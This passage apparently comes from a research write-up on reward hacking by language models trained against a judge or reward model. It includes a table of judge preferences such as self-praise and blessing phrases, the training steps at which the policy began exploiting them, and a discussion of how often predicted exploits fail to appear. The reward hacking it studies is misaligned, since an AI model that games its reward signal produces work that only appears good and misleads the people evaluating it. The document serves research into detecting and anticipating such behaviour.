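| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | Not reported | Never |

Within each task, hacking began later when the property tended to accompany poor answers. The covariance formula would suggest this, since the rest of the score offsets part of such a property's bonus. Hacking also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For specific words in answers to medical questions, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

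Someone who had found all eight of the judge's preferences and predicted that the policy would exploit each one would have been wrong about two. Such false alarms could be much more frequent with real reward models, which have many more preferences and probably weaker ones. Even a strong preference can go unexploited. The Skywork model in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment clearly preferred direct answers to hedged ones, but the policy trained against it became more confident only after the researchers added a length penalty.
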